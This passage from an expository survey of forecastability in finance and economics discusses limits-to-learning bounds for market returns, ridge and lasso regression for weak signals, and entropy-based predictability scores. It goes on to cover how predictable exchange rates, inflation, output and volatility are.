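Chen and his coauthors tried to prevent this problem by dividing each value by the standard deviation of the previous 36 months and capping extreme values. They also simulated pure noise with clustered volatility, and their 95% bound correctly stayed below zero, which suggests that ordinary clustering does not cause the problem. But the simulated series followed the same volatility rule throughout, and the real market's rule may have changed over 90 years. A 36-month window is also slow to adjust when volatility jumps.

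The derivation also assumes that the noise is independent of the predictors in all months, including later ones, which is a bigger problem for market returns. If share prices fall unexpectedly this month, the dividend-price ratio rises, and next month's forecast uses that higher ratio. The market's own past return is also one of the predictors. Past noise therefore affects the weights, which the derivation does not allow, and the resulting error could go in either direction. The simulations didn't test this, because they combined the real predictors with newly generated noise that had no effect on those predictors.

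The 95% bounds in the table are also the largest that Chen and his coauthors found across many model sizes. The 95% confidence level holds for a model size chosen in advance, so the true confidence in these bounds is below 95%.

### The Sharpe ratio of a perfect forecaster

A population R² of 20% would be worth a great deal to anyone who knew the signal. Chen and his coauthors use the fact that, if an investor varies a position in the market with the signal, the average squared Sharpe ratio of the monthly bets is

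population R²/(1 − population R²)

This is the signal-to-noise ratio. For an R² of 20% it is 0.25, so the typical monthly Sharpe ratio is 0.5, or about 1.7 a year after multiplying by the square root of 12. The ratio measured over the whole period would be somewhat lower because the bets vary in size, about 1.4 if the signal follows a bell curve. Holding the index from the earlier examples gives 0.43. With an R² of 2%, the same formula gives an annual ratio of about 0.5.

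Many economists would find an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.7 implausible for timing a single, heavily traded market. If investors knew the signal, competition should have removed most of it. A reward for risk can't easily explain such a high ratio either. In the formula price = E[m × payoff], the standard deviation of m divided by its average must be at least as large as the Sharpe ratio that investors can obtain, so the monthly standard deviation of m would have to be at least about half its average. Chen and his coauthors acknowledge that standard economic models don't easily produce so much variation.

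They reply that these models assume investors know the signal, whereas real investors have to learn it from the same short history as economists. This is a good reply, because investors who can't learn the signal can't earn the Sharpe ratio of 1.7 or trade the signal away. The Sharpe ratio is therefore strong evidence only against a large signal that investors can learn.

### What use is a signal that nobody can learn?

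Such a signal is worth nothing to a trader, because its population R² describes forecasts that no real person could make. Chen and his coauthors suggest using the bound to decide where to look, for example whether to pay $2 million for a dataset or give a team a year to study it. They compare forecasting with image recognition, where the error rate on a standard test fell from 26.2% to 15.3% in 2012 after a long period of slow progress.

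The comparison with image recognition is weaker than it looks. People could already recognize the objects in the pictures, so researchers knew that a much better score was possible. Researchers could also collect more pictures, but economists can't add more months to the historical record.

Whether a better model would help depends on the form of the signal. Chen and his coauthors prove that if the coefficients of all the features are independent random draws with the same variance, ridge regression with the right penalty is the best possible method. In that case, only more data would improve the forecasts. If the signal instead depends on a few combinations of variables, a model designed to find such combinations might learn it from the existing data. Selecting features first raised the best score for Treasury bills from 5% to 10%, but for the market only from 1% to 2%.

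An unlearnable signal could still help explain how prices behave. In *Market efficiency in the age of big data*, Ian Martin and Stefan Nagel (2021) point out that investors must estimate how a huge number of possible predictors relate to future cash flows. An economist with the full history may later find patterns that investors could not have known about. Chen and his coauthors add that even investors who learn as well as possible will react to some noise, which makes prices more volatile.

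### How strong a signal has to be

L also shows when an ordinary regression is worth using. If the regression includes the right predictors, its expected squared error is (1 + L) × Var(ε). The error of someone who ignores the predictors is Var(f) + Var(ε). The regression therefore wins only if

Var(f)/Var(ε) > L

so the signal-to-noise ratio has to exceed L. With one predictor and 240 months of data, a population R² above roughly 0.4% is enough. With 24 predictors and 120 months, the population R² has to be above 20%.

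In *Boundaries of Predictability*, Torous and Valkanov (2000) reached a similar conclusion for predictors that change slowly, such as the dividend yield. They proved that if the signal is weak enough relative to the noise, even the correct model forecasts no better than the historical average. In their simulations with 850 months of data (about 70 years), very weak signals still produced poor slope estimates, and the standard test could hardly distinguish a real relationship from none. They also warned that switching from monthly to daily data over the same years may add more noise than information.

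A penalty reduces L, but it also reduces how much of the signal the regression learns. Shen and Xiu (2025), in *Can Machines Learn Weak Signals?*, compared ridge regression with lasso, which penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. They studied signals so weak that, in large samples, a forecast of zero is almost as accurate as the best possible method. With a suitable penalty, ridge still beats the forecast of zero by a small margin. Lasso cannot beat it with any penalty, and regression with no penalty does much worse.

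Lasso selects some predictors and drops the rest. When every effect is tiny, the predictors that look best in past data often match the noise by chance. Ridge keeps all the predictors and gives each a small coefficient, so its forecast can combine many tiny effects. In 1,000 simulated samples with 500 observations, 300 predictors and a population R² of 5%, ridge beat the forecast of zero more than three quarters of the time. Lasso did so less than half the time, even when only about a fifth of the predictors had any effect. With the same share of useful predictors but a population R² of 50%, lasso did better than ridge. *Signal-to-noise ratio aware minimax analysis of sparse linear regression* (2025) also finds that ridge-type penalties are important at low signal-to-noise ratios, even if most predictors are irrelevant.

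Shen and Xiu found the same pattern in real returns. They forecast the annual market return for each year from 1965 to 2021 using 16 predictors, and monthly returns on individual shares using an updated version of Gu, Kelly and Xiu's data.

| Method | Market, annual R² | Individual shares, monthly R² |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | −81.08% | −1.25% |
| Lasso | −12.19% | 0.10% |
| Ridge | 0.80% | 0.19% |
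| Boosted trees, which use few predictors | −14.21% | −0.30% |
| Random forest, which uses nearly all predictors | 1.30% | 0.10% |
| Neural network with lasso-type penalty | −10.31% | 0.14% |
| Neural network with ridge-type penalty | 1.41% | 0.26% |

With only 57 annual forecasts, the scores around 1% could easily be due to luck. The differences of more than ten percentage points between similar methods are more informative. A researcher who had tried only lasso and boosted trees on the market might have concluded that it had no predictable signal.

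### How much of the signal a good method recovers

For weak signals, Shen and Xiu derived a formula for the score of ridge regression with the best penalty. With n observations and p unrelated predictors that are about equally important,

out-of-sample R² ≈ (n/p) × (population R²)²

Correlations among the predictors raise the score somewhat. With 600 months and 300 predictors, a population R² of 5% gives a score of about 0.5%, and a population R² of 1% gives only 0.02%. Halving the population R² cuts the score to about a quarter.

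The formula shows how the US market could have a large predictable signal despite the low scores. Chen and his coauthors trained their models on 684 months. If the population R² were 20% and the signal depended equally on about 1,400 unrelated features, the best ridge regression would score about 2%, close to what they observed. It would score about the same if the population R² were just over 2% and the signal depended on one or two variables. The score alone is consistent with either case, so the assumptions behind the bound matter a great deal.

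Even a strong signal is hard to learn when there are too many predictors for the number of observations. Dobriban and Wager, in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015), show that when predictors outnumber observations, the share of variance that the best ridge regression explains approaches n/p, the ratio of observations to predictors, as noise becomes negligible. For 12 months and 12,000 unrelated predictors, that limit is 0.1%, the same as Nagel calculated.

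In *High-Dimensional Learning in Finance*, Fallahgoul (2025) finds that with 12,000 features and a population R² of 2–3%, no method can learn reliably from less than 25–30 years of monthly data. Fallahgoul concludes that successful forecasts from 12-month windows must come from something simpler than the relationship the model was meant to learn, which supports Nagel's explanation. More than 30 years of data removes this obstacle but doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the signal.

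All these results assume that the signal keeps the same form. In *Is sophistication a panacea?*, Laguerre (2026) compares random-feature ridge regression with a forecast of zero when the link between predictors and returns can change after training. For each ridge penalty, Laguerre calculates the signal-to-noise ratio above which the regression beats the zero forecast. If the penalty is too light, the regression does worse than the zero forecast however strong the signal is. The same happens with any penalty if the signal depends equally on all of an unlimited number of underlying features.

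When the link changes, the model needs a stronger signal to beat a forecast of zero. If the signal is also weaker in the new data, the damage grows with the number of random features. Laguerre therefore recommends estimating the signal-to-noise ratio from past returns and choosing a penalty heavy enough for the model to keep its advantage if that ratio falls later.

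## Measuring predictability before fitting a model

Several research groups have proposed scores that measure how predictable a series is without requiring a forecasting model. A reliable score would settle much of the argument about poor forecasting records, because a low value would mean the series contains little predictable signal. Businesses also want such a score, since a retailer with thousands of products can't build a careful model for each.

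Most of these scores use entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms and in bits when calculated with base-2 logarithms. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, or 0.69 nats.

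### Spectral predictability

Any series is a sum of waves of different frequencies. In a series with a strong yearly cycle, a few frequencies account for most of the variance, while in pure noise all frequencies contribute about equally. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Predictability as a Fast Reliability Indicator*, compute the entropy H of the shares of variance at K frequencies and define

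Ω = 1 − H / ln K

Suppose there are four frequencies with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. Then H is 0.94, ln 4 is 1.39, and Ω is 0.32. Ω would be 0 if the shares were equal and 1 if there were only a single wave.

The spectrum contains the same information as the ordinary correlations between values at different times, so Ω cannot detect any other kind of pattern. For example, the chaotic logistic map with r = 4 gets about the same Ω as white noise.

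Ω can also be far too high. A random walk drifts slowly, so the lowest frequencies account for most of its variance. Over 120 months its level typically scores above 0.5, even though its changes are unpredictable. *Time Series Forecastability Measures* (Wang, Klee and Roos, 2025) suggests treating scores below 0.2 as a sign of low forecastability. By that rule, a share's returns would count as hard to forecast but its price would not.

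### Permutation entropy

Permutation entropy ignores the size of the values and uses only their order. A researcher slides a window of m values along the series, notes the ordering in each window, and finds the share p of each of the m! possible orderings. The score is

PE = −(sum of p ln p) / ln(m!)

Here a high score means an irregular series. Take the series 5, 8, 6, 9, 7, 10, 4 with m = 3:

| Window | Ordering |
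|---|---|
| 5, 8, 6 | lowest, highest, middle |
| 8, 6, 9 | middle, lowest, highest |
| 6, 9, 7 | lowest, highest, middle |
| 9, 7, 10 | middle, lowest, highest |
| 7, 10, 4 | middle, highest, lowest |

Two orderings have a share of 40% and one has a share of 20%, so the entropy is 1.05. Dividing by ln 6 (1.79) gives 0.59. Five windows can't contain all six orderings, so no series this short can score above 0.90. Longer windows need far more data, because there are 120 orderings of five values and 5,040 of seven.

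Permutation entropy can detect some patterns that the spectrum misses. The logistic map with r = 4 falls only when its value is above 0.75, and the next value is then always below 0.75. It therefore never falls twice in a row, so of the six possible orderings of three consecutive values, the decreasing one never appears.

But a random walk also scores below 1. Two rises in a row and two falls in a row each occur in a quarter of its windows, and the other four orderings each occur in an eighth, which gives a score of 0.97. An analyst who used prices instead of returns could mistake this gap below 1 for a weak signal. The score also ignores the size of moves, so a fall of 0.1% counts the same as a crash of 20%.

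### The entropy rate and Fano's inequality

Neither score measures how accurate a forecast could be. In 2010 Chaoming Song and his coauthors derived an upper limit on accuracy from entropy, using records of which cell towers people's phones had connected to. They found that an ideal algorithm could predict a person's next location up to 93% of the time, according to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025).

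The method starts from the entropy rate S, the uncertainty about the next state that remains when the whole past is known. Suppose there are C possible states and the best forecaster is right with probability Π. For a given Π, uncertainty is greatest when the other C − 1 states are equally likely. This leads to Fano's inequality:

S ≤ −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(C − 1)

The right-hand side falls as Π rises, so setting the two sides equal gives the highest accuracy compatible with S. For a market that can only go up or down, C is 2, so the last term is zero. The highest accuracy is then 50% for an entropy rate of 1 bit, 56% for 0.99 bits, and 63% for 0.95 bits.

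A small error in S therefore changes the calculated predictability a lot. If the estimate of S is 0.05 bits too low, a fair coin appears to be 63% predictable. Song and his coauthors estimated S by finding, at each point in the sequence, the length of the shortest stretch starting there that had not appeared before. These lengths are large in regular sequences, which repeat themselves. To get the estimate, they divided the logarithm of the sequence length by the average of these lengths. The result is exact only for an infinitely long sequence.

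Mixing units can cause an even larger error. Xu and colleagues write the estimator with a natural logarithm, which gives nats, but the inequality uses bits. Anyone who combines the two without converting would conclude that an ideal forecaster could predict a fair coin toss correctly 81% of the time.

The ceiling also depends on how the researcher defines the states. If they divide a share index into bands 500 points wide, the index will usually stay in the same band from one day to the next, so the no-change forecast will usually be right and the ceiling will be close to 100%. Some of the 93% for human movement probably also comes from people staying where they are.

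### Mutual information

The mutual information I is the amount by which a forecaster's information reduces the entropy of the future value:

I = H(future value) − H(future value, given the information)

*Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (Catt, 2026) builds on a known result that gives I a precise meaning for probabilistic forecasts. Suppose the penalty for each forecast is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Then I is the largest possible reduction in the average penalty, compared with a forecaster who knows only the long-run distribution.

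If the signal and the noise both follow bell curves, mutual information translates directly into R²:

1 − R² = exp(−2I)

A population R² of 1% corresponds to about 0.005 nats (less than 0.01 bits) per forecast, as Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin point out for share returns.

This also limits how well anyone can predict the direction of a return. Information can't reveal more about the return's sign than about the return itself, so if rises and falls are equally likely, the entropy of the sign given that information is at least 0.993 bits. By Fano's inequality, directional accuracy is then at most 55%. A perfect forecaster would actually be right 53% of the time, so this bound can't always be reached.

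Mutual information can vary a lot with the horizon, which a single score for the whole series would hide. Lo and MacKinlay found a correlation of 0.3 between one week's return and the next for an index that weights small and large companies equally. If each week depends only on the week before, the mutual information is 0.047 nats one week ahead and 0.004 nats two weeks ahead. In Catt's example of a monthly series with a yearly cycle, the current value provides 0.14 nats about the next month, almost nothing about six months ahead, and 0.49 nats about the same month next year.

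The formula for R² fails badly when volatility changes. In the earlier example, returns have a standard deviation of 2% after calm months and 6% after turbulent ones. Knowing which kind of month has just ended provides about 0.19 nats of information about the next return. The formula converts this to an R² of 31%, but the true value is zero because the information is only about the return's size, not its sign.

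### Diebold and Kilian's ratio

The measure behind Diebold and Kilian's figures for US investment spending is

P = 1 − (expected loss at the short horizon) / (expected loss at the long horizon)

The loss can be the squared error or any other penalty that suits the user. P equals the population R² when the loss is squared error, the forecasts are the best possible, and the long horizon is far enough ahead that the best forecast is the average.

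For example, if each value in a quarterly series depends only on the one before, and the correlation between consecutive quarters is 0.9, P is 81% one quarter ahead, 43% a year ahead and 19% two years ahead.

Calculating P, however, requires forecasts and therefore a model, and a poor model can make the series look less predictable than it is. P can also be misleading for prices. If a price follows a random walk, the variance of its forecast error grows in proportion to the horizon, so comparing one quarter with 40 quarters gives a P of 1 − 1/40, or 97.5%, even though P for the price changes is zero.

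### Shuffled copies

A score for real data should be compared with scores for noise, because noise rarely scores exactly zero in a short sample. In 1992, the physicist James Theiler and his colleagues described a general method for doing this, which they called surrogate data. A researcher makes many copies of the series, altered to remove the pattern in question, and counts how many score at least as high as the original. If 2 of 99 copies do, the p-value is (2 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 3%.

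What a low p-value means depends on how the researcher makes the copies.

| How to make a copy | What the copy keeps | What could explain a higher score for the original |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all the values | The values, but not their order | Any dependence on the past, including changing volatility |
| Keep the strength of each wave but shift its timing at random | Linear correlations | Nonlinear dependence, including changing volatility |
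| Subtract the average return, then flip signs at random | The size and date of each move | Predictable direction, or volatility that reacts differently to gains and losses |

Full shuffles are the most common choice but the least useful for returns. Large moves cluster in time and shuffling breaks up the clusters, so the original series can easily score higher than every shuffled copy even if its direction is unpredictable. Flipping the signs of the returns instead avoids most of this problem. Nagel's scrambled predictors relied on the same idea.

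### Do the scores track forecast errors?

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compared scores like these with the errors of forecasting models. Catt (2026), in *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information*, measured the mutual information between values up to 18 months apart in nearly 48,000 series from the M4 forecasting competition. Feistel, Domagk and colleagues (2026), in *Predictability Measures for Power Quality Time Series in Medium-Term Forecasting*, tested a range of scores on measurements from the German power grid. SVD entropy, which is low when short windows of a series mostly follow a single shape, performed best. Feng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Ranking*, compared the waves in each stretch of history with those in the stretch that followed. In October, Shu and Lampos (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Predictability Quantification of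 Multivariable Time Series*, introduced MAPS, a score for several variables at once.

| Study | Data | Score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Yang and colleagues | 28 datasets, 51 models | Spectral predictability | −0.65 with percentage error |
| Wang, Klee and Roos | Retail sales from the M5 competition | Spectral predictability | About −0.9 with percentage error |
| Catt | 47,992 monthly series | Mutual information | 0.11 to 0.13 with accuracy, using scaled errors |
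| Feistel and colleagues | 2,807 weekly series | SVD entropy | 0.76 or more with percentage error, weak with scaled error |
| Feng and colleagues | Electricity and weather | Estimated minimum error | Typically 0.8 or more with squared error |
| Shu and Lampos | Weather and flu | MAPS | 0.96 and 0.83 with accuracy |

These correlations range from about 0.1 to above 0.9, largely because the studies measured different things. Forecasts of a series that barely moves relative to its level have small percentage errors. Such a series also has low SVD entropy unless the researcher first subtracts the average, because a flat line accounts for almost everything in it. Both measures will then be low even if no model beats a simple benchmark. A scaled error removes this effect by dividing the model's error by the typical past error of a simple seasonal forecast. With scaled errors, the correlation in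 the power-grid study nearly disappears. For returns, the question is whether a model can beat a benchmark, so the low correlations with scaled errors are the better guide.

Catt's result is weak for single series but more useful for large groups. The median error for the tenth of series with the most mutual information was lower than for the tenth with the least, by 29% with a standard statistical method and 37% with a neural network. Ordinary correlation between past and future values did almost as well as mutual information, with rank correlations of 0.09 and 0.11 for the same two methods.

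The retail figure of 0.9 comes from comparing levels of aggregation, such as a store chain's total sales and the sales of single products. Adding up products averages out their noise, so totals are easier to forecast, and the score reflects that. This figure doesn't show that the score can identify the more predictable of two products.

Wang, Yang and colleagues calculated their scores from whole datasets, including the periods that the models had to forecast. They report a p-value of about 10⁻²¹, but a correlation of −0.65 across 28 independent datasets would give about 0.0002, so they probably counted several results from each dataset as separate evidence. They found that pretrained foundation models had errors 20–60% lower than older methods when spectral predictability was above 0.5, but almost no advantage when it was below 0.2, where share returns usually fall.

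Feng and colleagues' score uses the outcome itself. Their estimated minimum error includes the squared difference between the average of the past and the average of the forecast period, which nobody knows in advance. That difference also directly affects the model's error, so some of the correlation between the score and the error is built in. The estimate isn't a true minimum either, since on one electricity dataset it was 0.513, while five real models had an average squared error of 0.385. The method can help explain errors afterwards, but a forecaster can't use it beforehand to decide whether a series is worth modeling.

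### A score for several variables

MAPS rests on the same idea as Sugihara and May's forecasts from similar past states. If the variables contain a signal, similar histories should lead to similar futures. The calculation has four steps:

1. Cut the data into windows that contain the recent values of every variable, and rescale them.
2. For each window, find the most similar other windows. With 600 windows, the method uses nine.
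3. Compare what the target did next with what it did after each similar window, using a number that is 1 for the same shape, 0 for unrelated shapes and −1 for opposite ones.
4. Average these numbers for each window, drop any minus sign, and average over all windows.

If three similar windows give 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score for that window is 0.8. If they give 0.9, −0.8 and 0.2, the score is 0.1.

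Shu and Lampos first tested MAPS on six kinds of simulated series whose true predictability they could calculate, and found a correlation of 0.963 between the two. For weather and flu, they used the accuracy of a neural network as the reference and found correlations of 0.96 and 0.83. These correlations compare settings within one location, such as forecasting 7 or 28 days of flu cases. Each location had only eight or nine settings, and longer horizons are usually harder to forecast, so a score that merely fell as the horizon grew could also correlate well with accuracy. However, mutual information reached only 0.47 and 0.40 on the same test, so a high correlation was not guaranteed.

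Across 20 weather locations, the correlation ranged from 0.80 to 0.98 depending on the setting. An older score based on spectral entropy had correlations in almost the same range. MAPS had one clear advantage. When Shu and Lampos added weather data from neighbouring places, the forecasts improved and MAPS rose, but the older score largely failed to reflect the improvement.

They also trained models in one location and tested them in another. The score from the training data then had a correlation of only 0.09 with accuracy. The correlation rose to 0.68 when they included data from the new location, but a forecaster facing an unexpected change would not have that data.

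### Why they mislead in finance

Most of these scores use only a series' own past. They leave out variables such as the dividend yield, interest rates and company accounts, which provide the best evidence for a signal in returns. Catt warns that a high score is evidence of structure, but a low score doesn't rule it out. MAPS can include other variables, but it has to find months that are similar on all of them, and a few hundred months of data contain few close matches.

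The signals in returns are too small for the scores to detect in samples of ordinary length, even when the patterns are in a series' own past. The table shows roughly what happens to the scores when a signal with a population R² of 1% is added to pure noise. The figures for spectral predictability and MAPS are approximate calculations. The sampling error for mutual information is the average error in Catt's simulations, which covered both weak and strong patterns.

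| Score | Average for pure noise | Typical sampling error | Increase from the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral predictability, 120 months | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Mutual information, 240 values | About 0 | 0.027 nats | 0.005 nats |
| MAPS, 600 separate windows, 12 steps ahead | 0.08 | At least 0.002 | About 0.001 |

In each case the sampling error is larger than the effect of the signal, and for spectral predictability it is about ten times larger. Weather and electricity series don't have this problem, because their signals are often large. The correlations from those fields are therefore weak evidence that a score could distinguish a slightly predictable share index from an unpredictable one.

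Scores are also calculated from past data, and the pattern may change. In one of Feistel and colleagues' examples, a voltage series had low entropy and looked easy to forecast, but something in the grid changed during the test period and the percentage error reached 101%. In markets, traders may also remove a pattern by trading on it.

### How to judge a new problem

The scores are still useful for ruling out mistakes before anyone builds a model, provided that the forecaster uses them in a sensible order:

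1. **Define the forecast.** Choose the target, the horizon, the information available at the time and the benchmark. For a price, use returns, because almost every score is too high for the level.
2. **Decide how small a signal would still be useful.** Catt (2026), in *On the Limits of Prediction*, recommends setting a minimum amount of mutual information and keeping only the horizons that exceed it. If an R² of 0.5% would be enough, the minimum is about 0.0025 nats.
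3. **Check whether the data could reveal it.** Simulate noise with the same length and changing volatility, add a signal of that size, and calculate the score with and without it. If the two sets of scores overlap heavily, a low score on the real data means nothing, and it is better to go straight to step 5.
4. **Score the real series at each horizon.** Use only the data set aside for fitting, and compare the result with both shuffled and sign-flipped copies. A series that beats the shuffled copies but not the sign-flipped ones probably has predictable volatility, so it may be worth forecasting risk instead of returns.
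5. **Add outside information.** List the variables that could plausibly affect the target and check when each figure was first published. A low score for the series' own past is no reason to skip this step.
6. **Fit a simple model with a heavy penalty.** Ridge regression is a good start when many weak predictors may matter. Test it against the benchmark on later data, and use the limits-to-learning bound only if its assumptions about noise are reasonable.
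7. **Repeat the test in separate periods.** If the result comes from one decade, find out what was different about it before paying for more data or a larger model.

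## How predictability differs between economic series

Most of the evidence so far comes from share prices, where good forecasts usually explain about 1% of the variation or less. Predictability is very different in other economic series, and it can also differ between two features of the same series. For example, almost nobody can forecast next month's change in an exchange rate, but a three-term formula forecasts the size of its daily moves quite well.

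### Exchange rates

After the major currencies began to float in 1973, economists built models that explained exchange rates by differences between countries in money supply, output, interest rates, expected inflation and trade balances. Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, tested three of these models on the dollar's value against the mark, the pound, the yen and a trade-weighted average of currencies. They re-estimated each model as new data arrived and used it to forecast one to twelve months ahead. None of the models was more accurate than a forecast of no change in the exchange rate.

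The models failed even though Meese and Rogoff had given them a large advantage by using the actual values of next year's interest rates and money supplies, which a real forecaster would have had to predict. In a companion chapter, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models*, they checked whether the problem was bad coefficient estimates from only a few years of data. They replaced the estimates with a wide range of values from earlier research, and the models still did poorly up to a year ahead.

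Exchange rate models fit recent data much better than older data. In *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, Engel and Wu (2024) explain 24–38% of the variance of monthly changes in the dollar against seven currencies between 1999 and 2023. The same kind of model mostly explains less than 10% for 1973–1998. They attribute the improvement to central banks' commitment to inflation targets, which gives traders a clear reason to expect higher interest rates when inflation rises.

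But this explains exchange rates rather than forecasting them. Like Meese and Rogoff, Engel and Wu use interest rates and measures of financial stress from the same month as the change they explain. At the end of February, a trader doesn't know how they will change in March.

Charles Engel and Kenneth West showed in 2005 why a model can explain exchange rates well but forecast them poorly. If an exchange rate depends mostly on conditions that traders expect far in the future, it moves mainly when news changes those expectations. A model's failure to beat a random walk is therefore weak evidence that interest rates and inflation don't matter for currencies.

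For true forecasts, the gains are tiny. Kilic (2026), in *Virtue or Mirage?*, applied Kelly, Malamud and Zhou's method, with 12,000 random features, to eight currencies against the dollar. The predictors were interest rates, inflation, the gap between actual and potential output, and the exchange rate adjusted for price levels. With 60 months of training data, the out-of-sample R² against a no-change forecast ranged from −1.4% for the Canadian dollar to 1.5% for the yen. Only the yen, the Australian dollar and the Swiss franc had a positive R², and the average across currencies was negative at every regularization penalty. Engel and Wu's model explains two of these three, the yen and the franc, poorly, with an R² of only about 10%.

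Kilic also built trading strategies from the forecasts, and the best had an annual Sharpe ratio of almost 0.40. When he added a constant term to the regression, that strategy's profits were no longer statistically significant. The model had mostly been picking up each currency's average drift over the period.

Fan, Maneesoonthorn and Song (2025), in *A New Perspective of the Meese-Rogoff Puzzle*, are more optimistic. They let each coefficient drift, jump or switch off entirely, and tested seven economic models of the pound on 200 months from 2000 to 2017. One month ahead, the typical error was 0.9–1.6% smaller than the random walk's, which is an R² of about 2–3%. Few of the 84 individual comparisons were statistically significant. A joint test of them was highly significant, but the comparisons are far from independent because they all concern the same exchange rate over nearly the same months.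 The gains were about as large for monthly changes a year ahead as for next month's, and similar whether the predictor was interest rates, oil or copper. This suggests that much of the gain comes from something the seven models share, not from the economic theory behind each one.

Some apparent forecasting successes come from how researchers prepare the data. Many studies use monthly averages of daily exchange rates. If the daily rate is a random walk, changes in its monthly average have a correlation of about 0.25 from one month to the next, because a rise late in March lifts April's average more than March's. This correlation gives an R² of about 6%, even though the daily changes are unpredictable. Forecasting next month's average from the last daily rate, instead of from this month's average, cuts the squared error almost in half. *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* (2025), a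 Reserve Bank of Australia paper, finds that daily data can improve the accuracy of such forecasts by up to 40%.

Agyekum, Agyemang and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle*, forecast monthly averages of the Canadian dollar. They report that linear regression significantly beat the random walk, which forecasts no change, while four more complicated methods did not. Averaging alone could produce such a result. The test also covered only 18 months, and the regression's average percentage error was larger than the random walk's, which makes the reported improvement hard to interpret.

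In her 2013 survey, *Exchange Rate Predictability*, Barbara Rossi answered "It depends" when considering whether exchange rates are predictable. She found that linear models with few parameters worked best, and she called the random walk without drift the toughest benchmark. Newer evidence has not changed these conclusions much. A few currencies may have a monthly signal of 1–3%, but no method finds one reliably across currencies.

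### Inflation

Inflation is easier to forecast than exchange rates, because this quarter's rate is a good guide to the next. James Stock and Mark Watson's *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?* (2007) splits it into a lasting part and a temporary part:

πₜ = τₜ + ηₜ

τₜ = τₜ₋₁ + vₜ

Here π is inflation, τ is its underlying trend, η is a temporary shock such as a brief jump in petrol prices, and v is a permanent shock that shifts the trend. The ratio Var(v)/Var(η) is also called a signal-to-noise ratio, but unlike the one in earlier sections, it compares permanent shocks with temporary ones, and both are unpredictable.

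The ratio determines how strongly a forecaster should react to the latest figure. If the forecaster moves the old forecast a fraction w of the way towards the new figure, the best w satisfies

Var(v)/Var(η) = w²/(1 − w)

Stock and Watson's estimates imply a signal-to-noise ratio for inflation of about 1.9 for 1960–1983 and about 0.18 for 1984–2004, so the best w, the share of the latest forecast error to add to the next forecast, fell from 0.72 to 0.34. If the forecast was 2% and inflation came in at 4%, the forecaster should have raised the next forecast to about 3.4% in the earlier period but only 2.7% in the later one.

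The ratio fell because permanent shocks became much smaller while temporary shocks stayed about the same size. Forecast errors therefore shrank, and in that sense inflation became easier to forecast. But the trend moved so little that a simple average of recent inflation was nearly as good as the best forecast. In Stock and Watson's model, the squared error of the best forecast for the next quarter was 25% lower in the first period than that of a simple average of the previous four quarters, but only 4% lower in the second.

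This helps explain why Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian found in 2001 that inflation forecasts based on unemployment had been no better since 1984 than assuming that inflation over the next year would equal inflation over the past year.

Central banks may have caused much of this change. If a central bank raises interest rates whenever it expects inflation to exceed its target, and the policy works, it prevents the rise in inflation that a forecaster would have predicted. Unemployment could then affect inflation strongly and still be useless for forecasting it.

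A calm period can also end. In December 2020 the Federal Reserve's policymakers expected US consumer prices to rise by 1.8% during 2021, but they rose by more than 5%. In Stock and Watson's full model, the size of both kinds of shock can change over time, so its forecasts would have become more responsive to new figures, but only after the surge had begun.

### Output and recessions

Forecasts of economic growth lose their value within a few quarters. Before the pandemic, the correlation between US output growth in one quarter and the next was roughly 0.35. If growth in each quarter depends only on growth in the one before, the population R² is 12% one quarter ahead, 1.5% two quarters ahead and 0.2% three quarters ahead. Professional forecasters have more information, such as surveys and monthly production figures, but most of it concerns the current quarter and the next.

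Forecasts of growth for a whole calendar year look much better, partly because some of the quarterly growth rates that determine it are already known. Annual growth compares the average level of output in two years, so it depends on seven quarterly growth rates, from the second quarter of the previous year to the last quarter of this one, with weights proportional to 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Suppose quarterly growth is completely unpredictable. On 1 January, a forecaster who has all the past figures knows the first three rates, which account for (1 + 4 + 9)/44, or 32%, of the variance of annual growth. By the middle of the year, the known rates account for 89%.

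Economists are notoriously bad at forecasting recessions. Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Prakash Loungani examined forecasts for 63 countries in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (2018). Output fell in 153 of the country-years they studied, but the average private forecast in April of the year before had predicted only five of those declines.

Even an ideal forecaster would have a similar record. Suppose annual growth averages 2.5% with a standard deviation of 2%, so that output falls in about one year in ten. If the population R² a year ahead is 10%, the best forecasts have a standard deviation of only 0.6%. A forecast below zero would have to be four standard deviations below average, so the ideal forecaster would almost never predict a recession.

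Giving the probability of a recession would convey more of what the forecaster knows than the growth forecast alone. In this example, when the signal is one standard deviation below average, the growth forecast is still a healthy 1.9%, but the chance of a recession rises from 11% to 16%.

An, Jalles and Loungani found that forecasters usually underestimated the depth of a recession until the recession year was almost over. A weak signal can explain why forecasters missed recessions a year ahead, but not why they revised their forecasts so slowly, because an ideal forecaster would react quickly once bad news arrived.

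The best-known early warning of a US recession is a rise in short-term interest rates above long-term ones. Arturo Estrella and Frederic Mishkin showed in the 1990s that recessions tended to follow periods when this happened. It happened again in 2022, but no US recession began in the next two years. The country has had only about a dozen recessions since 1945, so one false alarm noticeably worsens the signal's record.

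### Volatility

GARCH models rely on the tendency of large price moves to follow large moves. The standard version, which Tim Bollerslev introduced in 1986, is GARCH(1,1):

hₜ₊₁ = ω + a·rₜ² + b·hₜ

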